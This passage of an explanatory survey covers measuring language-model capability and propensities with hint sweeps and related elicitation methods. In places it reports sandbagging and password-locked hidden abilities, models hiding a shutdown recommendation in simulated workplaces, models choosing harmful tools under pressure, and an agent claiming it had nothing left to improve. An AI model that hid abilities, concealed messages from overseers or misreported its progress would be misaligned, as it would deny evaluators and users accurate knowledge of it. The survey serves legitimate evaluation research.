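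A sweep with 11 levels and 20 attempts at each takes 220 runs per task, and many of them add little information. If the model almost always fails at level 1 and almost always succeeds at level 9, further attempts at those levels hardly affect the estimate. An adaptive method uses the results so far to choose the next level.

The oldest of these methods is the *staircase* from psychophysics. In a hearing test, the experimenter makes the tone quieter each time the listener hears it and louder each time they miss it. In a hint sweep, the evaluator lowers the hint by one level after a success and raises it by one after a failure, so the level moves up and down around the point where success and failure are equally likely. For the model with success rates of 2%, 10%, 40% and 90%, about 77% of the attempts would be at levels 2 and 3, on either side of the 50% point. The evaluator estimates the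 threshold by discarding the early attempts and averaging the levels at which the direction changed.

A staircase can also target a higher success rate. If the evaluator lowers the hint only after two successes in a row, the process balances where the success rate p satisfies p² = 1/2, or about 71%. Requiring three in a row raises this to about 79%. With only three or four hint levels, however, a staircase saves few runs over testing every level.

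#### Capability-adaptive hint scaffolding

*Staying in the Sweet Spot* presents SEELE, an adaptive search that runs while a model is training. The model learns by reinforcing its successful attempts at a problem over its failed ones, so it needs some of each. Li and colleagues show that the improvement from one training step is at most proportional to a(1 − a), where a is the success rate. This product is largest when a is 50%, so SEELE looks for the hint length that makes the model succeed half the time.

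The training set contains about 22,000 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B failed in all of eight attempts. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a solution of at most five steps for each, and a hint consists of the opening steps. SEELE divides 32 attempts at a problem into four rounds of eight:

1. In the first round, the model receives every step but the last, in case it is very weak.
2. SEELE fits the logistic curve to the success rate from that round and calculates which hint length should give 50%.
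3. The model makes eight attempts with that hint, and SEELE fits the curve again with the new result. It repeats this step for the remaining rounds.
4. The next time the problem comes up in training, SEELE starts from the last hint length instead of the longest one.

One round is not enough to fit a curve with three unknown values. SEELE therefore adds two assumed results, 0% success without a hint and 100% with the full solution, until it has tested those hint lengths. By the third and fourth rounds, the measured success rate was very close to the 50% target. The method also came within 2 percentage points of most other targets. It overshot a 25% target because by then the model could solve many of the problems more than 25% of the time without a hint.

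An evaluator could use the same search, since a(1 − a) also describes how much information an attempt gives about the position of a logistic curve that runs from 0% to 100%. But the evaluator would have to leave out the invented results. A wrong hint length wastes a few attempts in training, but in an evaluation, assuming 0% success without a hint could hide that the model sometimes succeeds unaided. Assuming 100% success with the full solution could produce a threshold for a model that can't use the hints. Eight attempts per round are also too few for a precise estimate on any one problem.

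The training results suggest that precision mattered less for SEELE's purpose. A straight line fits the data much worse than the logistic curve, but the model trained with it scored almost as well. Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 34.2% on six mathematics benchmarks when hint lengths were set using the logistic curve, 33.1% using the straight line, and 32.1% at random.

When the search runs during training, the model's need for hints changes as it learns. *AutoScaffold* (2026), in which a teacher model adjusts the hints as training proceeds, tracks this change by testing the student without hints on held-out tasks. In one update, unaided success rose from 19.6% to 34.7% on a type of task whose hints the teacher had revised, and from 21.6% to 47.4% on a type whose hints stayed the same, so at least part of the improvement came from training. Evaluators who compare sweeps from different stages of training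 also need to test the model without hints at each stage.

### When a larger hint makes a model fail

Staircases, isotonic fits and logistic curves all assume that a stronger hint never lowers the model's chance of success. *Hint Tuning* casts doubt on this. It gave growing portions of one model's long chains of reasoning to a second model that normally answers without such reasoning. Only 25–32% of problems, once solved, stayed solved as the portions grew.

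Some of the reversals, in which a longer portion turned success into failure, are probably real. The method splits a chain wherever the first model writes a phrase such as "wait", "hmm" or "on second thought", and these phrases tend to appear where the model rechecks what it has just written. A hint that ends there may therefore end on a mistaken idea, before the correction. SEELE's hints come from short, clean solutions, and most of its curves rise once and stay high. Raw reasoning thus seems a riskier source of hints than an edited solution.

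Chance could also produce many reversals. The algorithm in *Hint Tuning* takes one answer at each level and stops at the first success. If the analysis of reversals also used one answer per level, it would count every unlucky answer as a reversal. Suppose no hint does harm and a model succeeds 95% of the time at each of 25 levels. It would get all 25 right only 28% of the time, which is within the range that *Hint Tuning* reports. To show that a hint does harm, the evaluator has to repeat the attempts both at that level and at the lower level where the model succeeded. A drop from 19 successes in 20 to 8 in 20 would be convincing.

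Reversals are a serious problem for *bisection*, the search mentioned in the algorithm's comment. Bisection tests the middle level, discards the upper half of the scale after a success or the lower half after a failure, and repeats. Suppose a model reliably succeeds at levels 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 of a scale from 0 to 8 and fails at the others. It fails the first test, at level 4, so the evaluator discards all the lower levels. The model then succeeds at level 6 and fails at level 5, so the search gives a threshold of 6 after three tests. A level-by-level sweep would have found the success at level 2.

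Even when success rises steadily with hint size, bisection can discard the half of the range that contains the threshold if the evaluator makes only one attempt per level. A model with a 90% success rate at the middle level fails there one time in ten, and the search then moves to larger hints and never returns to the smaller ones. Repeating each test makes this error less likely, but it doesn't help when a larger hint actually lowers the success rate. A safer plan is to test a few widely spaced levels first, then every level around and below the lowest one at which the model succeeded.

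When success is not monotonic, one number can't describe the result. In the example, the smallest hint that works is level 2, so the elicitation threshold as defined here is 2. This is the relevant figure for a safety evaluation because a user needs only one hint that works. Level 6 is the lowest level from which every hint works, so an evaluator who wants to know how much help makes the model dependable should report 6 as well.

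### Smooth averages and sharp thresholds

Reversals and sudden jumps on single tasks tend to disappear in an average. Suppose hint levels run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the model goes from certain failure to certain success at a different level on each of ten tasks, starting at 0.1 for the easiest and ending at 1 for the hardest. The average success rate then rises by 10 percentage points per step. It would rise in the same way if the tasks were identical and the model's chance of success on each one rose by 10 points per step.

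At a hint level of 0.5, the model's average success rate is 50% on both sets. In the set with sharp jumps, it always solves five tasks and never solves the other five. In the gradual set, it solves each task half the time. Two attempts at each task are enough to distinguish the sets, because the results always match in the first set and differ for about half the tasks in the second.

Measurements on single problems look more like the set with sharp jumps. SEELE plots accuracy against hint length for 100 problems, with 100 attempts at each length. On most of them, accuracy stayed near zero until the hint revealed a critical share of the solution, then rose quickly to nearly 100%. The averages in van Adrichem and colleagues rise much more gradually, at least with masked hints. The two papers use different problems, models and hints, so the comparison is loose, but averaging over problems with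 different thresholds would produce this contrast.

Other success curves behave the same way. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from their environment, found jagged curves on single tasks and a smooth S-shaped average that became cleaner as the researchers included more tasks. It also proves that the average approaches a single S-curve if the tasks have similar midpoints and rise at similar speeds. If the tasks differ widely in these respects, the average can have another shape. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains such a case for repeated attempts. On each problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over a benchmark improves much more slowly because it includes a group of very hard problems.

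The shape of an average curve is weak evidence about how a hint works on any one task. When the average threshold is 0.5, the model may still solve one task with only a tenth of the solution, and in a safety evaluation that may be the task that matters. The evaluator can show this variation by plotting the distribution of single-task thresholds next to the average curve, with enough attempts per task to estimate each threshold reliably.

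### How much scores change between identical runs

Tasks without hints can be used to measure noise, as the hint comparison in *Puzzling-Bench* shows. *Puzzling-Bench* ran GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 twice each, once with the posted hints and once without. Both runs included 215 puzzles that never had a hint, so for these the second run repeated the first. Overall accuracy on these puzzles barely changed, but 9 to 13 of them went from right to wrong and a similar number from wrong to right.

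These changes occurred even though the software set the models' temperature to 0, which is supposed to make a model choose the most probable next word every time. The software also added a timestamp to each prompt, so the prompts weren't identical. Whatever the cause, about one puzzle in ten had a different result the second time. An evaluator who looked at a single puzzle could easily have mistaken such a change for the effect of a hint.

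The same noise gives a rough test of whether the hints helped. If about 5% of puzzles change in each direction by chance, a set of 40 should have about two changes each way, and the two counts would typically differ by about two puzzles. Without hints, Sol solved four fewer puzzles (10.5 percentage points), about twice the typical difference, and Opus solved six fewer (15.0 points), about three times the typical difference. The hints therefore probably helped, with stronger evidence for Opus, although the hinted puzzles were harder than the unhinted ones and their results may vary more.

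Most of the loss came from puzzles with more than one hint:

| Model and puzzles | With hints | Without hints | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, two or more hints | 11 of 17 | 7 of 17 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, one hint | 10 of 21 | 10 of 21 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, two or more hints | 9 of 19 | 4 of 19 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one hint | 11 of 21 | 10 of 21 | 1 |

Nobody assigned the number of hints at random, so we can't conclude that a second hint makes the difference. People who post puzzles probably add more hints when nobody has found the answer, so the puzzles with several hints may be the ones where help is most useful. To find out what a second hint adds, the evaluator would have to test the same puzzles with no hints, one hint and two hints.

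### Retesting only the failures

To save runs, an evaluator may test every task unaided and then give hints only on the tasks the model failed. This makes the hints look more effective than they are. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, with or without a hint. It solves about 30 on the first attempt. If the evaluator retries the other 70 with a hint, the model solves about 21 of them, and the score appears to rise from 30% to 51%.

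The error grows with more hint levels. If the evaluator tries four levels and counts a task as solved when any of them works, the model solves about 53 of the 70 failed tasks, and the score appears to rise to 83%. All of the increase comes from the extra attempts. This is *regression to the mean*, in which a group chosen for its bad results does better the next time because some of those results were bad luck.

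An and colleagues use this design in STaD. They test the hinted versions only on problems the model failed, and count a problem as solved if the model succeeds at any hint level. Their models give the same answer to a repeated prompt, so repeating it should change little. But each hinted version also rewords the question, giving the model another chance to interpret it correctly. If a failed problem had four rewrites, each with an independent 12% chance of success (the rate in the placeholder test), the model would solve at least one 40% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since a model that fails one rewrite is likely to fail the others. Even so, part of the improvement they report could come from rewording alone.

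The design also hides any harm that hints do. The model never receives a hint on a problem it solves unaided, so the evaluator can't see whether the hint would have made it fail, and the score with hints can only stay the same or rise. *Puzzling-Bench* avoided this by running every puzzle that had a hint both with and without it, which let it count answers that changed from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right.

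The most reliable remedy is to run all tasks at all levels. If that takes too much compute, the evaluator can use the first unaided run only to select tasks, then discard its results and run the selected tasks again at every level, including level zero. Guo and colleagues did this for SmolLM3, using one set of unhinted answers to select the questions and an independent set to measure the effect of the hints. In the example with useless hints, one new unaided attempt at each of the 70 selected tasks would succeed on about 21, the same as one attempt with a hint. When the hinted score combines several levels, the unaided comparison needs the same total number of attempts.

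## What a threshold shows about a model's capability

An elicitation threshold gives only a lower bound on capability because an evaluator can test just a few of the hints that might work. In the remainder problem, the model failed when the prompt named Fermat's little theorem and succeeded when it stated the method. A hint between these two, such as telling the model that the remainders of 7, 7², 7³ and so on eventually repeat, might have been enough, but nobody tried one. The threshold of 2 is therefore an upper limit on the help the model needs.

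### The lower-bound argument

Let H be the set of all possible hints for a task, including the empty hint. Each hint h has a size c(h), and the model succeeds with it at a rate s(h). If the success criterion is t, the least help the model needs is

c* = the smallest c(h) among all hints in H with s(h) ≥ t.

The evaluator tests a smaller set of hints, T, and finds

ĉ = the smallest c(h) among the hints in T with s(h) ≥ t.

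Every hint in T also belongs to H, so ĉ can't be smaller than c*. The threshold ĉ is therefore an upper bound on the help the model needs, and so a lower bound on what the model can do. The argument works for levels as well as bits, as long as the evaluator can rank an untested hint against the tested ones.

Testing more hints can lower ĉ or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. The same is true of better elicitation, which may raise s(h) enough for a smaller hint to meet the criterion. A threshold should therefore come with a description of the setup that produced it.

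The evaluator can only estimate s(h). A model that succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts could have a true success rate as low as 56%, at 95% confidence. For the evaluator to claim with the same confidence that the true rate is at least 80%, the model would need to succeed in all 20 attempts.

### Conditions for the bound

The bound applies to the ability under test only if the hint doesn't give away part of that ability. The level-3 hint in the remainder problem reveals that 7¹⁰⁰ leaves the same remainder as 7⁴ and that 7² leaves 10. A model that succeeds with this hint has shown that it can square 10 and find the remainder when 100 is divided by 13. Its success still gives a valid lower bound, but on a much narrower ability than reducing large powers.

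The success rate also has to exceed what guessing would achieve at the same hint level. If a hint rules out two of four options, a model that can't read the question would still average 50% by guessing between the other two, so a 50% criterion would give it a threshold.

Finally, the evaluator has to fix the list of hints and how to measure their size before running the model. Suppose they try 200 ten-word hints and one works. A ten-word hint was enough, but a user who doesn't know which one works would have to search through the list. Picking one hint out of 200 takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, of information that the word count leaves out. An evaluator who chooses the measure afterward can also make almost any successful hint look small.

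### What doesn't follow from a threshold

Success with a hint doesn't show how often a model would succeed without it. A model that needs the method in its prompt may state the method by itself in one attempt out of four, or in none of a million. Only a measure based on the model's own probability of producing the hint gives a minimum rate of unaided success, and that minimum can be far too small to matter.

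A model that fails at every tested level may still have the ability. No hint in T meets the criterion, so ĉ doesn't exist and the argument gives no information about c*. A hint outside T might have worked, or the evaluator's prompts may have been the wrong way to elicit the ability.

A high threshold doesn't show that a model is safe either. To call a model safe, an evaluator needs to know that users can't get dangerous performance from it with little help, which means knowing that c* is large. The sweep shows only that c* is no larger than ĉ. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation for risk assessment as one that produces an upper bound on how a model will score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. A hint sweep gives a lower bound on capability. To use a high threshold as evidence of safety, the evaluator has to argue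 that they searched for hints and elicitation methods at least as well as any likely user would.

### Abilities that prompts miss

Researchers have tested how well such searches work by hiding abilities on purpose. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) used models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and tried to recover those abilities without it. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough, even when the demonstrations covered only part of the subject. When the researchers had no demonstrations but could judge the model's answers, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) often worked too, though less reliably.

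Later experiments used circuit-breaking to strengthen the lock. Circuit-breaking is training that disrupts a model's internal activations when it begins to produce a targeted kind of output. On multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, prompts such as solved examples and a prewritten opening for the answer restored the ability of both the ordinary locked models and the circuit-broken ones. On programming problems, only further training restored the circuit-broken models' ability. Fine-tuning on the task and training the model not to refuse requests each worked.

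A hint sweep that relied on prompts would probably have found a threshold for the password-locked models on the multiple-choice questions but not on the programming problems, although the models had the ability to do both. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* acknowledges that these artificial models differ from elicitation failures that might occur naturally. If a model deliberately underperforms on a test, its threshold can overstate the help it needs in the same way.

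Ordinary models can also have abilities that emerge when only a small share of their parameters is trained. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* fine-tuned a small, randomly chosen set of a model's parameters and measured how much this closed the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap. Training thousands to tens of thousands, still a tiny share of a model with billions, closed 95% of it. A logistic curve fits the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap closed, much as one fits the relationship between hint length and accuracy.

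Like a hint threshold, those parameter counts are upper bounds on the minimum, because a better choice of parameters might have needed fewer. They also limit how much the training could have added. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, or about 200 characters of plain text. That is enough for a short rule or an instruction about the answer format, but not for a large collection of solutions. The result is therefore good evidence that the model already had much of the ability, but it doesn't show what the training added.

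For agents, the instructions and the software around the model can make as much difference as training. In a 2026 case study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a prompt for a poem-writing model so that a judge with hidden preferences would score the poems highly. The agent could learn those preferences only by requesting scores, up to a fixed budget. Its results roughly doubled at every budget after the researchers made two changes. They added a note that near-perfect scores were possible, with general advice on searching. They also had a fresh copy of the agent take over after each submission, starting with a summary and the files.

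The note alone had a large effect on a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its score rose from 0.133 to 0.412 on the study's normalized scale when the researchers told it only that the task was learnable and near-perfect scores were possible. By contrast, just telling Opus to keep working achieved little. In 13 of 15 such runs, the agent claimed it had nothing left to improve, with more than half its budget left on average.

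Under the definition used here, the note is a hint because it tells the agent how high the score can go, though it reveals nothing about the judge's preferences. The fresh copies of the agent are not a hint. A hint sweep with the default agent would have started from an unaided score that was too low. The evaluator would probably have concluded that the agent needed to know some of the judge's preferences to reach a score it could reach without them. The study covers one type of task, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other types.

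### Revealing an ability or teaching it

These results favor strong elicitation methods, but a strong enough method can add the ability the evaluator is trying to measure. Fine-tuning a model on thousands of solved chemistry problems may teach it chemistry. A hint that fully explains how to solve a problem can also teach the model, but only for that conversation. An evaluator who then credits the original model with the ability will overestimate what it can do.

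#### More samples from the original model

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's *accessible support* as the set of behaviors it can practically produce within a finite budget. Training elicits a capability if it makes those behaviors more frequent, and creates one if it adds new behaviors to the set. The type of training doesn't determine which happens. Reinforcement learning may only amplify answers the model already gives, while imitation of examples can bring in something new if the examples come from a stronger model or a long search.

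Their argument uses a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose the original model gives answer a with probability p(a) and answer b with probability p(b), and the two answers earn rewards R(a) and R(b). After ideal training, the new probabilities q satisfy

ln[q(a)/q(b)] = ln[p(a)/p(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)]/β,

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the right answer starts at 1%, the only wrong answer has the other 99%, and the reward term is 6, the right answer ends at about 80%. A score that jumps from 1% to 80% looks like a new ability, but the training only changed how often the model gives an answer it already had. If the right answer had started at one in a billion, the same reward would leave it below one in a million.

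This suggests sampling the original model many times to check whether it ever succeeds. The same test works for hints. Before deciding that a hint supplied an idea, the evaluator can run the model several hundred times without the hint and look for the idea in its answers. The evaluator should read the successful attempts, because over hundreds of tries a model may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

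The test is less useful for long tasks. Li and Liu describe abilities behind a *barrier*, where the model must get through a series of unlikely intermediate steps. Ordinary sampling almost never gets through all of them, but a search that saves partial progress might. The dividing line also depends on how many attempts are allowed, so a behavior that appears once in 10,000 attempts is accessible with 100,000 attempts but not with 100. Li and Liu accept this and call accessible support a diagnostic concept without a unique way to measure it. Their paper is theoretical and reports no experiments of its own.

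#### How much the model learns from the training data

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much information a model absorbs during fine-tuning. As the model goes through n training examples, they record the surprisal of each correct answer just before the model trains on it. They call the i-th of these values ℓᵢ. After training, they measure the average surprisal L on new examples. The *excess description length* is

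EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL.

EDL adds up how much worse the model predicted during training than it does at the end. If the training answers are random, the model can't learn anything that helps on new examples, so the expected EDL is zero however long training lasts.

Two models might both start at 2 bits per answer and be at 0.2 after 1,000 examples. The first drops to 0.2 after five examples, so its EDL is 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits. The second improves at a steady rate over all 1,000 and has an EDL of about 900 bits. Their scores before and after are identical, but the first model seems to have needed only a reminder of what the task was.

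The two models also differ in how EDL per example changes with the amount of training data. With ten examples, it is 0.9 bits for the first model and about 0.01 for the second, which has barely begun to improve. With 1,000 examples, the figures are 0.009 and 0.9. Donoway and colleagues propose using this pattern to tell whether training reveals an ability, in which case EDL per example falls steadily, or teaches one, in which case it may rise at first. The rise occurs because some tasks require several pieces of knowledge before the model can handle new examples.

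One reported experiment supports this interpretation. After a model learned a related skill, such as multiplication written with an operator, a later task changed from the teaching pattern to the revealing pattern and needed about 10 to 100 times less information. *Bits That Count*, which reports EDL experiments on several model families, finds that a few bits from a single example can sometimes unlock a large part of a model's maximum performance. One example can do this because it shows which of several known responses the task calls for. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model could reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one sample answer shows it which kind to give.

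However, even a small amount of information can be new to a model. The code to a four-digit lock takes only about 13 bits, but no model could have learned it beforehand. A low EDL is therefore better evidence of a hidden ability when the training helps with many different problems than when it helps with one. Likewise, a hint that helps with only one problem may contain its solution, but one general sentence that helps a model solve a hundred varied problems can't contain all hundred solutions.

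EDL has practical limits too. It depends on the training method, so comparisons have to use the same one. Learning the answer format can be mistaken for a revealed ability, so Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the words of the answer itself. Their analysis covers fine-tuning on examples but not yet reinforcement learning.

#### The same training on smaller models

A third kind of evidence comes from giving the same small training set to models of different sizes. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 29 chains of reasoning from DeepSeek R1 recovered substantial reasoning performance. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse, although they became better at predicting such chains. Twenty-nine examples are unlikely to teach reasoning from scratch, so the larger model probably had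 most of the ability already. But larger models may also learn more from each example, which this comparison can't rule out.

### Who would supply the help

If a user can easily provide a hint, it may not matter for a safety evaluation whether the hint draws out an ability the model already has or teaches it something new. A method copied from a textbook may be new to the model, but the model can still do the task once a user supplies it. The evaluator therefore has to consider where the model would get such help in actual use.

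Expert users can supply the largest hints, but someone who can write out most of the solution may not need the model, which then mainly saves them time. It is more worrying when the threshold is low enough that a person who could not do the task alone could supply the hint. An evaluator can test this by asking people with different amounts of training to write hints without seeing the solution. In most sweeps, the person or model that writes the hints has seen the solution, and so knows which of many true statements is useful. A real user may not know this, but can read the model's failed attempt and respond to the mistake, which a fixed set of hints can't do.

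A search engine can supply general methods but not facts specific to one problem. Searching for how to find the remainder of a large power would quickly turn up Fermat's little theorem, but no web search would reveal that claim 147 in a company's expense file is the bad one. If users will have search, it is fairest to give the model a search tool at level zero, so that the threshold measures help the model couldn't look up.

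Another model can act as the expert. A model that refuses a dangerous task as a whole might still answer an innocent-looking question about the method, and a user could pass that answer to a less capable model that doesn't refuse. To check for this, evaluators can ask publicly available models to write hints from the task description alone and see which hint levels they reach. Many attempts can also replace a hint if the user can recognize a success.

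Redwood Research compares evaluators with users by their labor and skill. Its example is a red team (people who try to get dangerous behavior from a model) of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber lone terrorists and be more skilled. If the team can't find a hint that works, those terrorists probably can't either. But the team's failure wouldn't show that everyone working on openly released models would also fail, because together they have far more time and may discover better methods of training or running the model.

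Any such conclusion also goes out of date. A new way of running agents could lower the threshold of an unchanged model, as the poem experiments illustrate. If the model remains on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the evaluation as methods improve and restrict access if the threshold drops too far, but nobody can withdraw the model's parameters once they are public.

### Thresholds for behaviors

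Some evaluations measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, such as whether it takes risks, flatters the user or ignores instructions. Researchers call such a tendency a *propensity*. The lower-bound argument is of little use for measuring propensities. If a model behaves recklessly after a strong enough prompt, that shows it can behave recklessly, as almost any capable model can, but the prompt may have created the behavior.

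A threshold for a behavior combines two properties. Suppose a model's tendency has a default strength d, each level of prompting adds an amount k, and the behavior appears when the total reaches b. The threshold is then

(b − d)/k.

With b = 2, a model with a default tendency of 0 that moves by 1 per level has a threshold of 2. A model with a default tendency of 1 that moves by 0.5 per level has the same threshold, even though it is less suggestible and more inclined to the behavior without a hint.

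#### An evaluation with seven prompt strengths

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) measured the two properties separately in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. They tested 12 models on four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and answering questions without knowing the answer. For each propensity, they ran every model without a system prompt and with seven different ones, ranging from a strong push one way (−3) through a neutral instruction (0) to a strong push the other way (+3).

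Each test had about 250 easy questions with three options, so that wrong answers would reflect preferences and not a lack of ability. For example, a model may have to choose between a red pot with $100 and a blue pot with $101. Even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference for red leads to the wrong choice. The researchers had GPT-4.1 estimate the range of preferences that would lead to the right choice on each question, then calculated which strength of preference best explained a model's answers. Unlike an ordinary success curve, the curve for a preference rises and then falls as the preference grows, because too strong a preference can be as harmful as too weak a one.

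The table gives some of the results. The default is the measured preference with no system prompt. The last column is the correlation between prompt strength and measured preference, where 1 means the preference rose linearly with prompt strength.

| Model | Propensity | Default | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Avoiding risk | −2.79 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 | Seeking company | 0.17 | 0.99 |
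| GPT-4o | Seeking company | −0.22 | 0.60 |
| Nemotron | Seeking company | −0.14 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 3-4B-T | Avoiding risk | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.2 | Answering without knowing | −0.57 | 0.95 |

In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the correlation was at least 0.90. Most models could therefore be pushed in either direction, whatever their default. Llama 3.2 was strongly inclined to take risks without a prompt, while Llama 3.3 had almost no preference about company but followed the prompts closely. A test that used only a strong prompt could have made the two look alike. Most of the exceptions were in seeking company, where Nemotron showed almost no consistent response.

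A high correlation can accompany a small effect. Llama 3.2 has a correlation of 0.95 for answering without knowing, yet its measured preference stayed negative even when the prompt pushed it toward positive. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that the model either couldn't follow the prompts or resisted them. Evaluators should therefore report both the model's default preference and how far each prompt moved it.

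#### Changing one feature of the situation at a time

Harmful behaviors are harder to measure because they are rare without encouragement. For *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, built 11 simulated workplaces where a model could do something its users wouldn't approve of, such as hiding a message that recommends shutting the model down. The first versions typically produced no such behavior, so the researchers adjusted the scenarios until it appeared.

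They point out that this procedure can mislead. Suppose an evaluator keeps rewriting a scenario in which the company threatens to replace the model, stops when the model misbehaves, and then finds that removing the threat makes the misbehavior less common. The drop could be regression to the mean rather than evidence that the model was protecting itself, because the evaluator kept a version that had produced misbehavior partly by chance. To limit this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their adjustments on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

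They then varied 12 features independently in more than 600,000 runs with 23 models. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and the users', telling it not to act in ways humans would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult people. Three of these four are instructions. Whether the misbehavior would achieve anything had only a small effect, which is some evidence that the models weren't pursuing an outcome. The researchers had tuned the scenarios to produce misbehavior, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

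#### Pressure from the prompt and from the task

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models a choice between a safe tool and a harmful one that would complete the same task, and increased the pressure through means such as deadlines and shortages. Under high pressure, all the models the paper highlights chose the harmful tool more often than they did under none, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 79.0% of cases. The tool's name also affected the choice. OpenAI's o4-mini chose the harmful tool in 15.8% of cases when its name sounded harmful and 59.3% when it sounded harmless, although the description carried the same warnings.

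The safe tool in this benchmark always returned an error, so a model could finish its task only with the harmful one. This resembles what *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) calls agentic pressure, which arises as the permitted actions become slow, costly or impossible. Urgent wording in a prompt is a different kind of pressure, and a model that doesn't use the harmful tool in response to it may still do so when the safe tool fails. An evaluator who increases both pressures at once can't tell which one produced the threshold. A better design would test each level of urgent wording with a safe tool that works and with one that fails.

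It also helps to measure suggestibility separately. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) recommends varying the user's confidence, status and urgency, and how often the user disagrees, to see when a model gives up a correct answer. The evaluator could also use prompts graded on the same scale of strength to push the model toward something harmless, such as a preference for blue. If the model adopts that preference as readily as it adopts reckless behavior, the threshold for recklessness mostly reflects general suggestibility. If it resists the harmless push but becomes reckless after only mild prompting, the threshold is better evidence of a reckless tendency.

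## Comparing and forecasting models with hinted scores

Evaluators often want to know which of several models is best at a task, or how well a larger model will do before anyone trains it. Unaided scores don't help with either question when every available model scores near zero. Suppose two models have success rates of 0.1% and 0.8% on every problem of a 60-problem exam. If each makes one attempt per problem, there is a 58% chance that both score zero. If a hint raises their success rates to 20% and 40%, they should solve about 12 and 24 problems, and the better model will almost always score higher. This works only if the hint doesn't change which model is better.

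Near-zero scores cause the same problem in forecasting. A *scaling law* is a curve that researchers fit to the results of small models and extend to larger ones. If the small models all score near zero, their results fit both a curve that is about to rise steeply and one that stays flat. Van Adrichem and colleagues fit a standard scaling law to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models' scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. The law predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would score close to 100%, but it scored 12%.

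### The joint law

Their solution is to fit one law to hint level and model scale together. They used the Delphi models, which cover 12 training budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ floating-point operations, and four released families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-3) with five or six models each. The Delphi models answered 256 problems from GSM8K. The released models answered 60 AIME problems, 176 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, or both. Each model received truncated and masked solutions at eleven hint levels, from 0 to 1. The law is

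L(C, H) = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

- **L(C, H)** is the predicted accuracy of a model of scale C at hint level H.
- **C** is the base-10 logarithm of the training compute or the number of parameters, so it rises by 1 when scale grows tenfold.
- **F** is the floor, and the predicted accuracy never falls below it.
- **B** and **A** are the lower and upper limits of the S-shaped curve. (The paper writes L for the lower limit too.)
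- **β₁** and **β₂** set how far a unit of scale and a unit of hint level move a model along the curve.
- **β₃** shifts the whole curve.

The table uses made-up values that roughly resemble the Delphi results with masked solutions: F = 2%, B = 0, A = 1, β₁ = 1.5, β₂ = 9 and β₃ = −35.5.

| Training compute | Hint level | β₁C + β₂H + β₃ | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0 | −7 | 2% (the floor) |
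| 10¹⁹ | 0.5 | −2.5 | 7.6% |
| 10²² | 0 | −2.5 | 7.6% |
| 10²³ | 0 | −1 | 26.9% |

The smallest model with half the solution does as well as a model with a thousand times its compute and no hint. The *exchange rate* between hint level and scale is β₂/β₁, here 6, so a hint level of 0.5 has the same effect as three tenfold increases in compute. The figure is roughly similar for the real Delphi models. With half the words of the solution visible, they began to score above the floor at about a thousandth of the compute they needed without a hint.

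The law also turns a difference between two thresholds into a difference in scale. For a success criterion t between the two limits and above the floor, the threshold is

H = [ln((t − B)/(A − t)) − β₃ − β₁C]/β₂.

With a criterion of 50%, the thresholds in the example are 0.78 for the 10¹⁹ model and 0.28 for the 10²² model. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the threshold by 1/6, so it reaches zero at about 10²³·⁷ operations. Forecasting the unaided score means extending this line.

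The exchange rate applies to one model family, one benchmark and one kind of hint, and part of it may reflect leakage. On GSM8K, van Adrichem and colleagues removed the line that gives the final answer, but they describe replacing other mentions of the answer only in the truncated solutions. So a masked solution can still show the answer in its last calculation, and some of the small models' gains may come from copying it.

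The law is an approximation even where it works well. It has only six adjustable values for each family, and its average error on the scores it was fit to was 3.1 percentage points for masking and 3.3 for truncation. Separate curves for every model and hint level had smaller errors, 1.8 and 1.6 points respectively, but needed between 42 and 102 adjustable values.

### How well the forecasts did

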